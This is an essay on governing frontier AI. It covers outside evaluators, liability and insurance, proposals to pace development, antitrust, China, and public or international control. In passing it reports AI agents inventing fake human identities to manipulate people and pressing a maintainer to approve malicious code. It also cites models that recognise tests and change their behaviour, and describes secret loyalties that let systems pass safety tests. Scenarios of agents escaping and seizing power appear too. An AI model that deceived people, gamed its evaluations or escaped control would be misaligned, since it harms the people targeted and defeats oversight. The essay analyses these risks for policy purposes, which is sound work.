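Public testers can make the same mistakes as companies. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) reports that agents created fake human identities to manipulate people during one of the institute's own cybersecurity tests. Bot Mutiny reports that the model was Claude Mythos 5 and that it pressed a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but its containment needs outside scrutiny.

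A public body could influence companies without the power to compel them. Euro NCAP has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997, and *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* notes that manufacturers take part even though testing is voluntary. But car buyers have a personal reason to prefer a safe car. A business choosing an AI model bears only a tiny part of the risk of a catastrophe, so a safety rating would probably affect its choice less.

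Shared standards would also make results easier to compare. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says evaluators now use inconsistent methods, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). She adds that they can miss important abilities if they test a model without the software that turns it into an agent.

Pooled funding could separate evaluators from the companies they judge. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from a common fund or a government. Neither kind of funding exists yet, so Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Accenture therefore has a large commercial relationship to protect, much as Andersen did. Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded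 evaluators. A levy needn't be large, since 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate would raise about $68 million a year, close to the $71 million in commitments that METR raised from donors.

The best evidence for going further comes from an experiment on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

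Random assignment would be harder in AI, because it needs many qualified auditors and only a few groups could now take METR's place. AI audits would also be harder to check, because two honest experts may disagree about whether a model is safe, whereas the Gujarat researchers could recheck a chimney with another instrument. But paying auditors from a common fund and having a second team repeat part of their work would be possible even with few auditors.

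### What liability changes

Courts could reward caution without deciding in advance how a company should achieve it. Under fault-based liability, a company pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Which rule applies affects what a company does about dangers that no accepted precaution covers.

Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, and each year there is a 1% chance that its AI agents escape and do $500 billion of damage. Amodei has suggested that a swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause damage in the hundreds of billions. Better containment would cost $0.8 billion a year and halve the risk to 0.5%. It would save society an expected $2.5 billion a year (0.5% of $500 billion), so the company ought to buy it.

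The table shows how much the containment would save the company in expected damages. The figures for a fault-based rule are based on the assumption that a court would find the company negligent without the containment but not with it.

| Rule | If the company could pay the full $500 billion | If it can lose only its $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $2.5 billion, so it buys the containment | $0.5 billion, so it doesn't |
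| Fault-based liability | $5 billion, so it buys the containment | $1 billion, so it buys the containment |

Because the loss is larger than the company's worth, strict liability no longer gives the company enough reason to buy the containment, even though it costs less than a third of what it is worth to society. Fault-based liability works better here because buying the containment removes the company's liability entirely, while under strict liability it only halves it. But if the containment cost $2 billion, the company would not buy it under either rule, although society would still gain.

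The fault-based result also depends on the court knowing what a careful company would have done, which is doubtful in a field with few accepted standards. Once the company has bought the containment, its victims bear the remaining $2.5 billion of expected damage each year, so the company has little financial reason to invent better protection or to ask whether it should run the agents at all.

Even a very large company has this problem. Anthropic's available cash and credit would cover less than a third of the damage in the example. Its $1.5 trillion valuation is three times the loss, but it mostly reflects expected future profits, and much of it would vanish after such a disaster. Some catastrophes would also leave nobody able to sue.

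Amodei wants companies to remain liable under existing law when they fail to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect a company from liability, and that liability isn't enough by itself. The first point conflicts with SB 813, which would have given certified developers legal protection. Mowshowitz agrees with both points, and thinks liability isn't enough because "the incentives do not line up".

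Outside evaluators could make fault-based liability more effective. If an evaluator warned a company in writing that agents could fool its monitors, and the company did nothing, victims of a later accident would have strong evidence of negligence. This risk gives cautious company lawyers a reason to keep evaluators out, which is one argument for making access compulsory.

### What insurers will cover

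In theory, insurance could solve part of the problem of limited assets. If the law required the company in the example to insure the $400 billion it couldn't pay on its own, a well-informed insurer would charge at least $4 billion a year without the containment and $2 billion with it. Installing the containment would then save the company more than it cost. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the company and could refuse to cover reckless work.

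No insurer sells anything close to that much cover. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers against very large losses, had somewhat more than $700 billion of capital in 2025, and they need it for hurricanes and earthquakes too. Insurers also have no history of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a price. They usually rely on claims being small, numerous and unrelated, but one flaw in a popular model could harm thousands of customers at once.

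Insurers have therefore covered modest AI losses and tried to avoid large ones. Munich Re has insured companies against poor performance by AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up AIUC began offering up to $50 million of cover for AI agents that meet its standard. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would cover 0.06% of the loss in the example.

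The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a way to charge companies for risking disasters too large for them to pay for. When a smaller accident could have become such a disaster, the court would add punitive damages for the risk the company took. If an accident did $10 million of damage but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $500 billion, the punitive damages would be $500 million. A large developer could pay that, so it would have a reason to prevent the near miss. American courts would resist, however, because the Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and here they would be 50 times. A legislature would probably have to create a separate charge.

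Nuclear power had a similar problem in the 1950s, when private insurers wouldn't cover the worst accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, American reactor operators must buy all the private insurance available and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. Together these provide about $16 billion, and Congress decides how to pay for anything beyond that. Sharing losses gives each operator a reason to care about its rivals' safety, and a similar fund could do the same for AI companies. But this cap on liability protects the industry from the full cost of its worst accidents, so the United States has never relied on liability alone to keep reactors safe and also requires operators to have a public licence.

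## Could companies and governments slow AI development together?

Lawsuits and insurance could make carelessness more expensive, but each company would still decide how fast to develop AI. In 2026, people inside the companies began asking for a way to slow everyone down at once.

AI company employees acted first, with the July petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They feared that once AI automates AI research, it could improve faster than people learn to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that would make a slowdown possible, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing these tools voluntarily, before the government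 got involved.

On 12 September, Amodei called for a slowdown for two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And after the attack on Hugging Face, he feared that a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had little to study. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

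His plan has three steps: evaluators inside every frontier company, common safety standards and limits on speed among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

Altman replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). The only specific promise in his reply was to admit evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, agreed more cautiously (Goertzel, 2026, *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*). Trump called the premise a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (both quoted in Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). Two weeks later he signed the White House Accord, which has four layers of control, none of them on the speed of AI development.

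### Pacing and pausing

A pause stops some activity, such as training new frontier models, until a set date or until a condition is met. Pacing lets progress continue more slowly. Amodei says pacing means giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm that they have.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing in a way that is easier to measure, as influencing when AI above a specified level of ability first appears in a country or in the world. For example, a rule might delay such a model by six months, from June 2027 to December. A short pause can count as pacing, but the resulting delay may be small, because a company that stops training for six weeks and keeps inventing better methods could make up most of the lost time.

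### What to limit

A rule could limit what goes into AI development, how capable the resulting models are, or what companies do with them, and each kind of limit has its own loopholes.

| Limit | How to check it | How a company could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for research on capabilities | An auditor verifies logs of every computing job | Hide chips, or label capability research as safety work |
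| Use of new models in AI research | Evaluators inspect records of which model did which job | Disguise the work, or claim that a new model isn't significantly better |
| Pretraining loss | Every developer tests its models on the same text | Make a model worse at predicting unimportant text, or improve it after pretraining |
| Abilities that require proof of safety | Outsiders test the model and review the company's evidence | Write a persuasive but weak argument, or test the model badly |
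| Release dates | Anyone can see a release | Keep using the model internally |

Release dates are the easiest to check, but delaying releases does little to slow self-improvement, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

The most detailed proposal for slowing AI through compute is *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A company would log every job on its chips, recording who ran it, on what hardware and for how long. It would classify the jobs by purpose, publish each purpose's share of compute, and let an independent auditor check the figures. In the paper's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capability research and 19% for serving customers. Under a limit, research might fall to 19% and serving customers might rise to 51%. The chips would keep earning money, so this slowdown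 would cost a company less than leaving them idle.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", meaning very fast AI self-improvement, by about a year. The cap would probably have to tighten over time. Reducing the share of a company's compute used for research from 64% to 15% cuts its research compute by a factor of 4.3, but if its total compute quadrupled every year, its research compute would return to the original level in a little over 12 months.

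The paper acknowledges that it has no precise definition of capability research, so it counts any work that makes models more capable, even if that work also makes them safer. This closes an obvious loophole, but some useful safety research would then have to compete for the same 15%.

Pachocki has proposed limits on pretraining loss, which developers would agree not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. He acknowledges that losses are hard to compare between companies. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a developer could cheat by deliberately raising its model's loss. For example, a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z, so a developer could train it to give every token containing a Z a probability of one in 500 million. If 1% of the tokens in the test contained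 a Z, the average loss would rise by about 0.2, enough to hide more than a year of OpenAI's recent progress. Larsen and colleagues still think such a limit would be useful alongside others.

In September, Amodei preferred "checkpoints", under which a model that could break out of common sandboxes, for example, would need certified alignment properties before release. According to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026), he considered limits on compute or on the internal use of AI easier to game. The AI Futures Project prefers compute caps because nobody yet knows how to certify that a model is aligned. Anthropic's trouble defining "a strong argument" in its own safety policy supports that view, and auditors can at least check a compute cap by counting chips.

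### A speed limit on self-improvement

By November, Amodei was also proposing a limit on the internal use of AI. His second essay outlines a federal law with five parts: risk assessments whenever a company starts to train or internally deploy a new frontier model, mandatory outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and a government power to block models whose safety hasn't kept up with their abilities.

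Under the speed limit, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models, and a qualified agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding. He doesn't want to ban using AI to filter data and speed up calculations, which companies have done for years.

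A 60-day wait doesn't cost 60 days of progress, because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose a new model lets a company do research *k* times as fast, and the company has to wait *W* days to use it. The wait then costs:

lost time = W × (1 − 1/k)

If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, the work done during a 60-day wait would have taken 40 days with the new model, so the company loses 20 days. Over six such models, it would lose 120 days, or 28 days if each wait were 14 days.

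The rule would also have to cover everyone. If only Anthropic waited, and it sold a new model during that time, a rival could in principle use the model for AI research before Anthropic did.

### What Anthropic's own delay achieves

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment. It has also delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve their alignment and the security of their weights. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied by then. More than 100 technical staff, including several of the most senior people working on capabilities, are moving to alignment, security and safeguards, and dozens had already moved.

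Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives this estimate and others for the waiting periods. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence.

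| Measure | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI automates nearly all white-collar work | Delay before superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months, for 60 to 90 days | About 3.5 to 5 months, for 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

The estimate of two to three days assumes Anthropic postpones one training run while the rest of its research continues. Its staff can keep running experiments and use what they learn in the January run. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The estimates for waiting periods are more generous because they assume companies adopt the wait throughout the period of rapid progress. Lifland also assumes the 60-to-90-day wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. All his figures are medians with wide uncertainty. Gould and Bostock's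 results aren't an independent check, because a mistake in the underlying model would affect them too.

Amodei and Lifland could both be right about the six weeks. A company can lose customers when a product is late, even if its research barely slows down. The delay may also be worth more than two or three days of safety, because Anthropic plans to spend the time protecting the weights, and over 100 people will be doing different work long after January. But none of these measures provides anywhere near the extra year or two that Amodei said in September would greatly reduce the risk.

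Other companies haven't necessarily slowed down either. The day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

### Why rivals may not be allowed to agree

A company can legally delay its own model, and a rival can choose to follow its example, but an agreement between them to delay is legally riskier. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts almost always rule against deals between rivals to restrict output. If the leading developers agreed to postpone their next models, customers could argue that this was such a deal and sue for three times their losses.

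Good intentions wouldn't necessarily protect companies from antitrust law. In 1978, a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned its members from competing on price because cheap engineering would be unsafe. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. Companies can also misuse cooperation on safety. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research programme to delay equipment that would reduce pollution. The carmakers settled and agreed not to do this.

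Courts are more tolerant of shared technical standards, and competitors may lobby together for a law. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce put the question to its contributors and offered, as one possible answer, that existing law can already recognise genuine, narrowly tailored safety cooperation. That seems plausible for sharing test methods or incident reports, but much less certain for an agreement on speed. Amodei expects such an agreement to need government support, and has suggested that the government mediate and grant an antitrust waiver.

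Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

In the Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". An exemption could shelter a cartel. Price competition has already slowed Anthropic's revenue growth, so companies could profit greatly from a safety agreement to release fewer models if they kept selling the old ones at full price. Hanley and Rao propose a structure for safety talks to use until Washington provides real leadership.

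An antitrust exemption could exclude discussion of prices, wages or customers, require officials to attend the talks, and expire after a year or two. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan, though customers could still sue. A delay required by law, such as a 60-day wait for every developer, would avoid most of the antitrust problem because the companies wouldn't have to agree on anything.

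### China

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers kept their current speed, an American slowdown of one or two years would erase that lead. Amodei therefore wants to widen it by denying China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and cracking down on smuggling, remote use of foreign chips, theft of model weights, and distillation (training a model on a better model's answers).

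Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. This is probably right, but Chinese developers also do a lot of original research, so they would still narrow the gap with American companies.

According to Parekh's summary, Amodei lists four possible agreements with Beijing. He thinks a ban on using AI for biological weapons is feasible, but that testing before release under a global standards body would be hard to enforce. He considers a limit on how fast AI systems improve themselves barely possible, and a full pause unlikely any time soon.

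Around the time of President Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. If Chinese or American AI agents escaped and attacked computers in the other country, a quick call might stop the victim from mistaking an accident for an act of war. The hotline wouldn't limit what either country builds. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they signed their first agreement to limit nuclear weapons.

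### Checking an agreement

An agreement on training would be easiest to verify through hardware. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips draws roughly 150 megawatts, as much as a small city, so satellites and electricity records can help inspectors find it. Inspectors could then compare their chip counts with factories' sales records. To learn what the chips are doing, they could use a method that the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in training, the developer would hand over its training records, and inspectors would rerun short stretches of the training to confirm that the records produce those snapshots.

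Chips that China makes for itself would be harder to count than chips from TSMC. Large data centres also become less necessary over time. If training methods get three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would need about 11,000 two years from now.

A speed limit on AI self-improvement would require much more intrusive checks. Inspectors would have to know which models were helping with which experiments inside a rival country's best laboratories, and neither government would want to reveal that. In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause development and cited treaties on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the company gave few specifics but said the leading labs would need a credible way to show they had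 slowed down.

The history of arms control gives some support to both optimists and sceptics. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. The United States withdrew in 2019, after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. The treaty that banned biological weapons in the 1970s had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme after signing it. The agreement Amodei considers most feasible, a ban on using AI for such weapons, could fail in the same way because compliance would be very hard to inspect.

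China would also need a reason to sign. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should threaten to throttle China's AI development to get a mutual deal. The United States could use export controls to make that threat. But Anthropic argues publicly that democracies must lead in AI, and a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that a slowdown is a way to keep China behind. The United States may have to decide whether to give up some of its lead for a slowdown that both countries can verify.

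The Toda Peace Institute argues that if frontier AI is as risky as Amodei says, a coalition of democracies can't govern it alone. It wants a United Nations process on verification, with the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks helping to set the standards.

### Those who would stop, and those who wouldn't slow down

The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he thinks the driver has to stop the car. In September he understood Dario Amodei to be proposing a slowdown to 50. After the November essay, he revised that figure to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

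Lifland also wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious. The two countries would then negotiate a long slowdown. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume development, but as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. Lifland expects it to take many years, longer than any plausible lead over China would last. A lead might be enough if researchers needed only an extra year or two.

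In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) writes that superintelligence could arrive around early 2028, and that avoiding catastrophe may require a pause or aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months. That is probably too soon for a treaty, so he recommends pressuring the companies and California.

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would delay enormous benefits, including cures. Others oppose even the slower pace he supports. Trump said it would give China an advantage. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had already dissented two days before the September essay appeared. Huang has an obvious interest, since a slowdown might reduce Nvidia's chip sales, but developers who want less competition also have an interest in slowing down.

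In the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on heavy investment, that a pause would scare investors away, and that restarting would be difficult. He considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. A long pause might well cause a crash, but investors returned to AI after the slumps of the 1970s and 1980s, so a crash wouldn't necessarily prevent superintelligence from ever being built. His argument also gives little reason to oppose a 60-day wait.

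In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving proposes that one frontier company test whether a pause would spread. The company would stop training more capable models, and perhaps stop all its capability research, and move those staff to alignment and products. It would define the pause to suit its own teams, invite others to join, and resume if they didn't. It would lose some of its lead, and how much would depend on how long it waited for an answer. Because it would be acting alone, it wouldn't need an antitrust exemption or a treaty with China to begin.

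## Would public or more widely spread control be safer?

Evaluators, insurers and even a coordinated slowdown would leave today's developers in control of frontier models. Some reformers want to put the models under public control or spread control among more developers. Having many independent developers gives each one less power but creates more places where safety can fail. Officials can watch each developer more closely when there are only a few, but a careless or corrupt one can then do more harm.

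### Few developers or many

Suppose each of n developers has a 2% chance every year of a grave failure, such as losing control of a model, and that the failures are independent. The chance of at least one failure in a year is:

1 − 0.98ⁿ

By this measure, having one developer is safest, but the formula leaves out how much damage each failure does. The table shows the expected harm per year under three assumptions about smaller developers, counting a failure at a sole developer as 100 units of harm.

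| Developers | Chance of at least one failure | Expected harm if a failure is equally bad at any developer | If harm is proportional to a developer's share of the industry | If harm is proportional to the square of that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 5.9% | 6 | 2 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 9.6% | 10 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 18.3% | 20 | 2 | 0.2 |

An engineered pandemic would kill as many people whichever developer's model helped to make it, so having fewer developers reduces that danger. Having more developers reduces the danger that one of them seizes power, because a company with a tenth of the industry probably couldn't take over a country, but a company with no rivals might. People who disagree about the right number of developers often disagree about which of these catastrophes is more likely.

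Real failures would be correlated, because developers use similar methods and hire each other's staff. A flaw in a common technique could affect all of them in the same year. If their failures always coincided, the chance of at least one would stay at 2% however many developers there were, but no unaffected developer would be left to help. The blog Planned Obsolescence warns that misaligned American and Chinese military systems might cooperate against both governments. Rivalry can also raise each developer's risk. If racing doubled it to 4% and failures were independent, the chance of at least one failure among five developers would be 18.5%, about the same as for ten developers at 2%.

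*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, tentatively opposes merging Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) into one project, mainly because a merger would concentrate power. AGI means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. A merger would reduce racing between Western companies, but regulation could do some of that too. Pooling chips might extend the American lead over China and leave more time for caution, or it might prompt China to centralise as well. Thieves would have fewer projects to target, but the merged project would be a more valuable target. Forethought stresses that it is very unsure of its conclusion.

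However, having several developers may not prevent that concentration for long. Planned Obsolescence argues that once AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in ability, and police and armies might then depend on one company's AI to protect them from that same AI. Regulators could try to keep several companies at a similar level, but this would be hard, and a tighter race would leave less time for safety.

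### Public ownership

Spencer Ackerman calls for full nationalisation in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). Whichever government was in power would then decide what to build and release. The US Constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes private property, and buying Anthropic alone would cost around $1.5 trillion, based on its valuation when it listed on the stock market.

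Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate in June 2026. It would require companies with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue to issue enough new shares to give a public fund half of each company. The bill covers chips, data centres and advanced robotics as well as models. The fund would be worth about $7 trillion, according to Sanders's office in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The government would pay nothing for the shares because the bill treats the transfer as a tax, but companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

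A commission of seven would vote the fund's shares and choose its representatives on company boards. The president would appoint the commissioners from lists supplied by the leaders of the House and Senate, with no more than four from one party, and could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. The board representatives could legally put public safety ahead of profit. With half the votes, the commission could block a shareholder decision but would need some support from other shareholders to pass one.

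Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but his bill would make that difficult. It bars the commission from using its votes in ways that coordinate competing companies' conduct. The commission could therefore press Anthropic to delay a model, but probably couldn't arrange for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to delay together. The clause is meant to prevent a government-run cartel, but it would also rule out the kind of joint restraint many in the industry say they need.

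The strongest objection to public ownership is that the government would come to depend on the companies' profits. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, argue that this happened in Norway, where oil wealth has made the government reluctant to act on climate change. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, a little over $1,000 per American. If a safety pause cut AI companies' share prices by 20%, each person's payment would fall by about $200, and people would complain to politicians. Nathan Sanders and Schneier propose taxing the companies instead, for example on their data centres' energy use. Such a tax would also raise less money if AI companies slowed down, but it wouldn't give the government a stake in their share prices.

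In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer objects to even partial government ownership because officials would choose which firms and technical approaches to support, which he considers a threat to innovation and free speech. His objection is probably stronger for ordinary AI products than for tests of dangerous capabilities, where the market does little to reward caution.

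### A government-led project

A government could also run frontier development itself. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. The government could do this without buying any companies. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), it could take so much of the available computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model.

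If the US government ran a Manhattan Project for AI, the president and a few appointees would probably make the main decisions, with Congress controlling the budget. The original Manhattan Project cost roughly $35 billion in today's money, less than Anthropic's current yearly spending on compute. A modern project that replaced the leading companies would need hundreds of billions of dollars. The Congressional Research Service cites a forecast of nearly $600 billion in American AI investment for 2026 alone.

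Centralising AI development could make it easier to stop. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that a halt would involve fewer developers, and that an alarmed government could use its project to enforce one. But other countries would probably see the project as a weapons programme and respond with their own. Forethought adds that a government that centralised AI to beat China would find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial moment. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. Its leaders feared a German bomb, but the work continued after they learned in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near building one, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for that reason.

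### An international laboratory

CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, lets governments share equipment that few of them could afford alone. Each member state has one vote on CERN's council. People use "CERN for AI" to mean three things, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024): a laboratory that trains frontier models, one that applies AI to public goods such as medicine and clean energy, or one that studies how to make AI safe.

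A single frontier laboratory could save money on security. If protecting one developer against foreign spies cost $10 billion, protecting five would cost $50 billion. But the laboratory's members would still need to pay for training. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies, and estimates that the largest training runs of 2030 would need a cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. By comparison, CERN's annual budget is between $1 billion and $2 billion. Belfield thinks an allied project would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by a company or a single state. In practice, the United States would have the largest say because it has most of the chips.

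A shared international developer would also have to decide who gets its models. If every member got a copy, dangerous abilities would spread to all of them, and if none did, governments would be paying for something they couldn't use. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) leaves open whether a shared developer could balance these concerns. International projects are also slow. Seven partners agreed in 2006 to build ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, and under the schedule announced in 2024 it won't use its full fusion fuel until 2039.

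A laboratory for safety research would be cheaper and could start sooner. Its scientists would need plenty of compute and access to the companies' latest models, and the companies could refuse that access unless a law required it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns that companies might also do less safety research of their own, and suggests giving their safety researchers joint appointments at the laboratory.

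### An international inspectorate

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries with civilian nuclear programmes aren't diverting material to weapons, but it doesn't build reactors itself. It relies on inspections, cameras, seals and accounts of each country's nuclear material. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes the bargain behind this system, in which countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology.

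Belfield proposes offering countries chips in return for inspections. An international AI agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier developers, and countries without a certificate couldn't import the most advanced chips. The threat of losing chips could work better than the equivalent threat for nuclear goods, because many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each export-controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

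Inspection is also by far the cheapest kind of international control. The IAEA's regular budget is a little over €400 million a year. Its board of 35 governments decides whether a country has broken the rules and can refer it to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. An AI inspectorate would need more software specialists. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that inspectors could review code, check safeguards and assess a developer's safety culture, but a developer might hide its code or move the work to an organisation unknown to them.

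Inspectors can weigh uranium, but they have no comparable way to measure what an AI model might do. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that even full access to a model's weights and training records doesn't solve this, because some models recognise tests and change their behaviour. Inspectors could still count chips and check that a developer ran the tests it promised.

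The nuclear system also has a political flaw that would matter more for AI. It requires full inspections of countries without nuclear weapons but lets the five recognised nuclear powers decide which of their facilities to open. An equivalent AI treaty would require inspections of countries that can't build frontier models and largely exempt the United States and China, which can. An inspectorate would add little safety unless those two agreed to the same inspections as everyone else.

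### When the government is the danger

All these public bodies would give officials more power over AI, and officials could abuse it. The most detailed study of the worst case is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought. Someone who seizes power today needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove that obstacle in three ways:

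- A head of government could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only the leader.
- The head of an AI project could build in a secret loyalty, so that military systems pass their safety tests and later act for that person.
- A few senior people could keep the strongest AI to themselves and use its help with weapons, hacking, persuasion and strategy to gain power.

Moving AI from companies to a government would make some of these routes harder and others easier. A chief executive would have less chance to plant a secret loyalty, but a president who controlled the only AI project could use all three routes. Forethought's work on centralisation also argues that a single project would leave fewer independent experts able to expose a secret loyalty.

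Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects set and enforce rules against helping anyone seize power illegally, check their models for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several independent groups. They also recommend that governments adopt principles for their own use of AI, increase oversight of frontier projects, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one provider.

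Buying AI systems from several providers could greatly reduce the risk from secret loyalties. If each provider's system has a 2% chance of containing one, an army that relies on a single system faces that 2% risk. If two of three independent systems must instead approve any use of force, the risk that at least two are compromised is about 0.12% (3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³). The benefit disappears if one person can give orders to all three providers, as a president could under full nationalisation.

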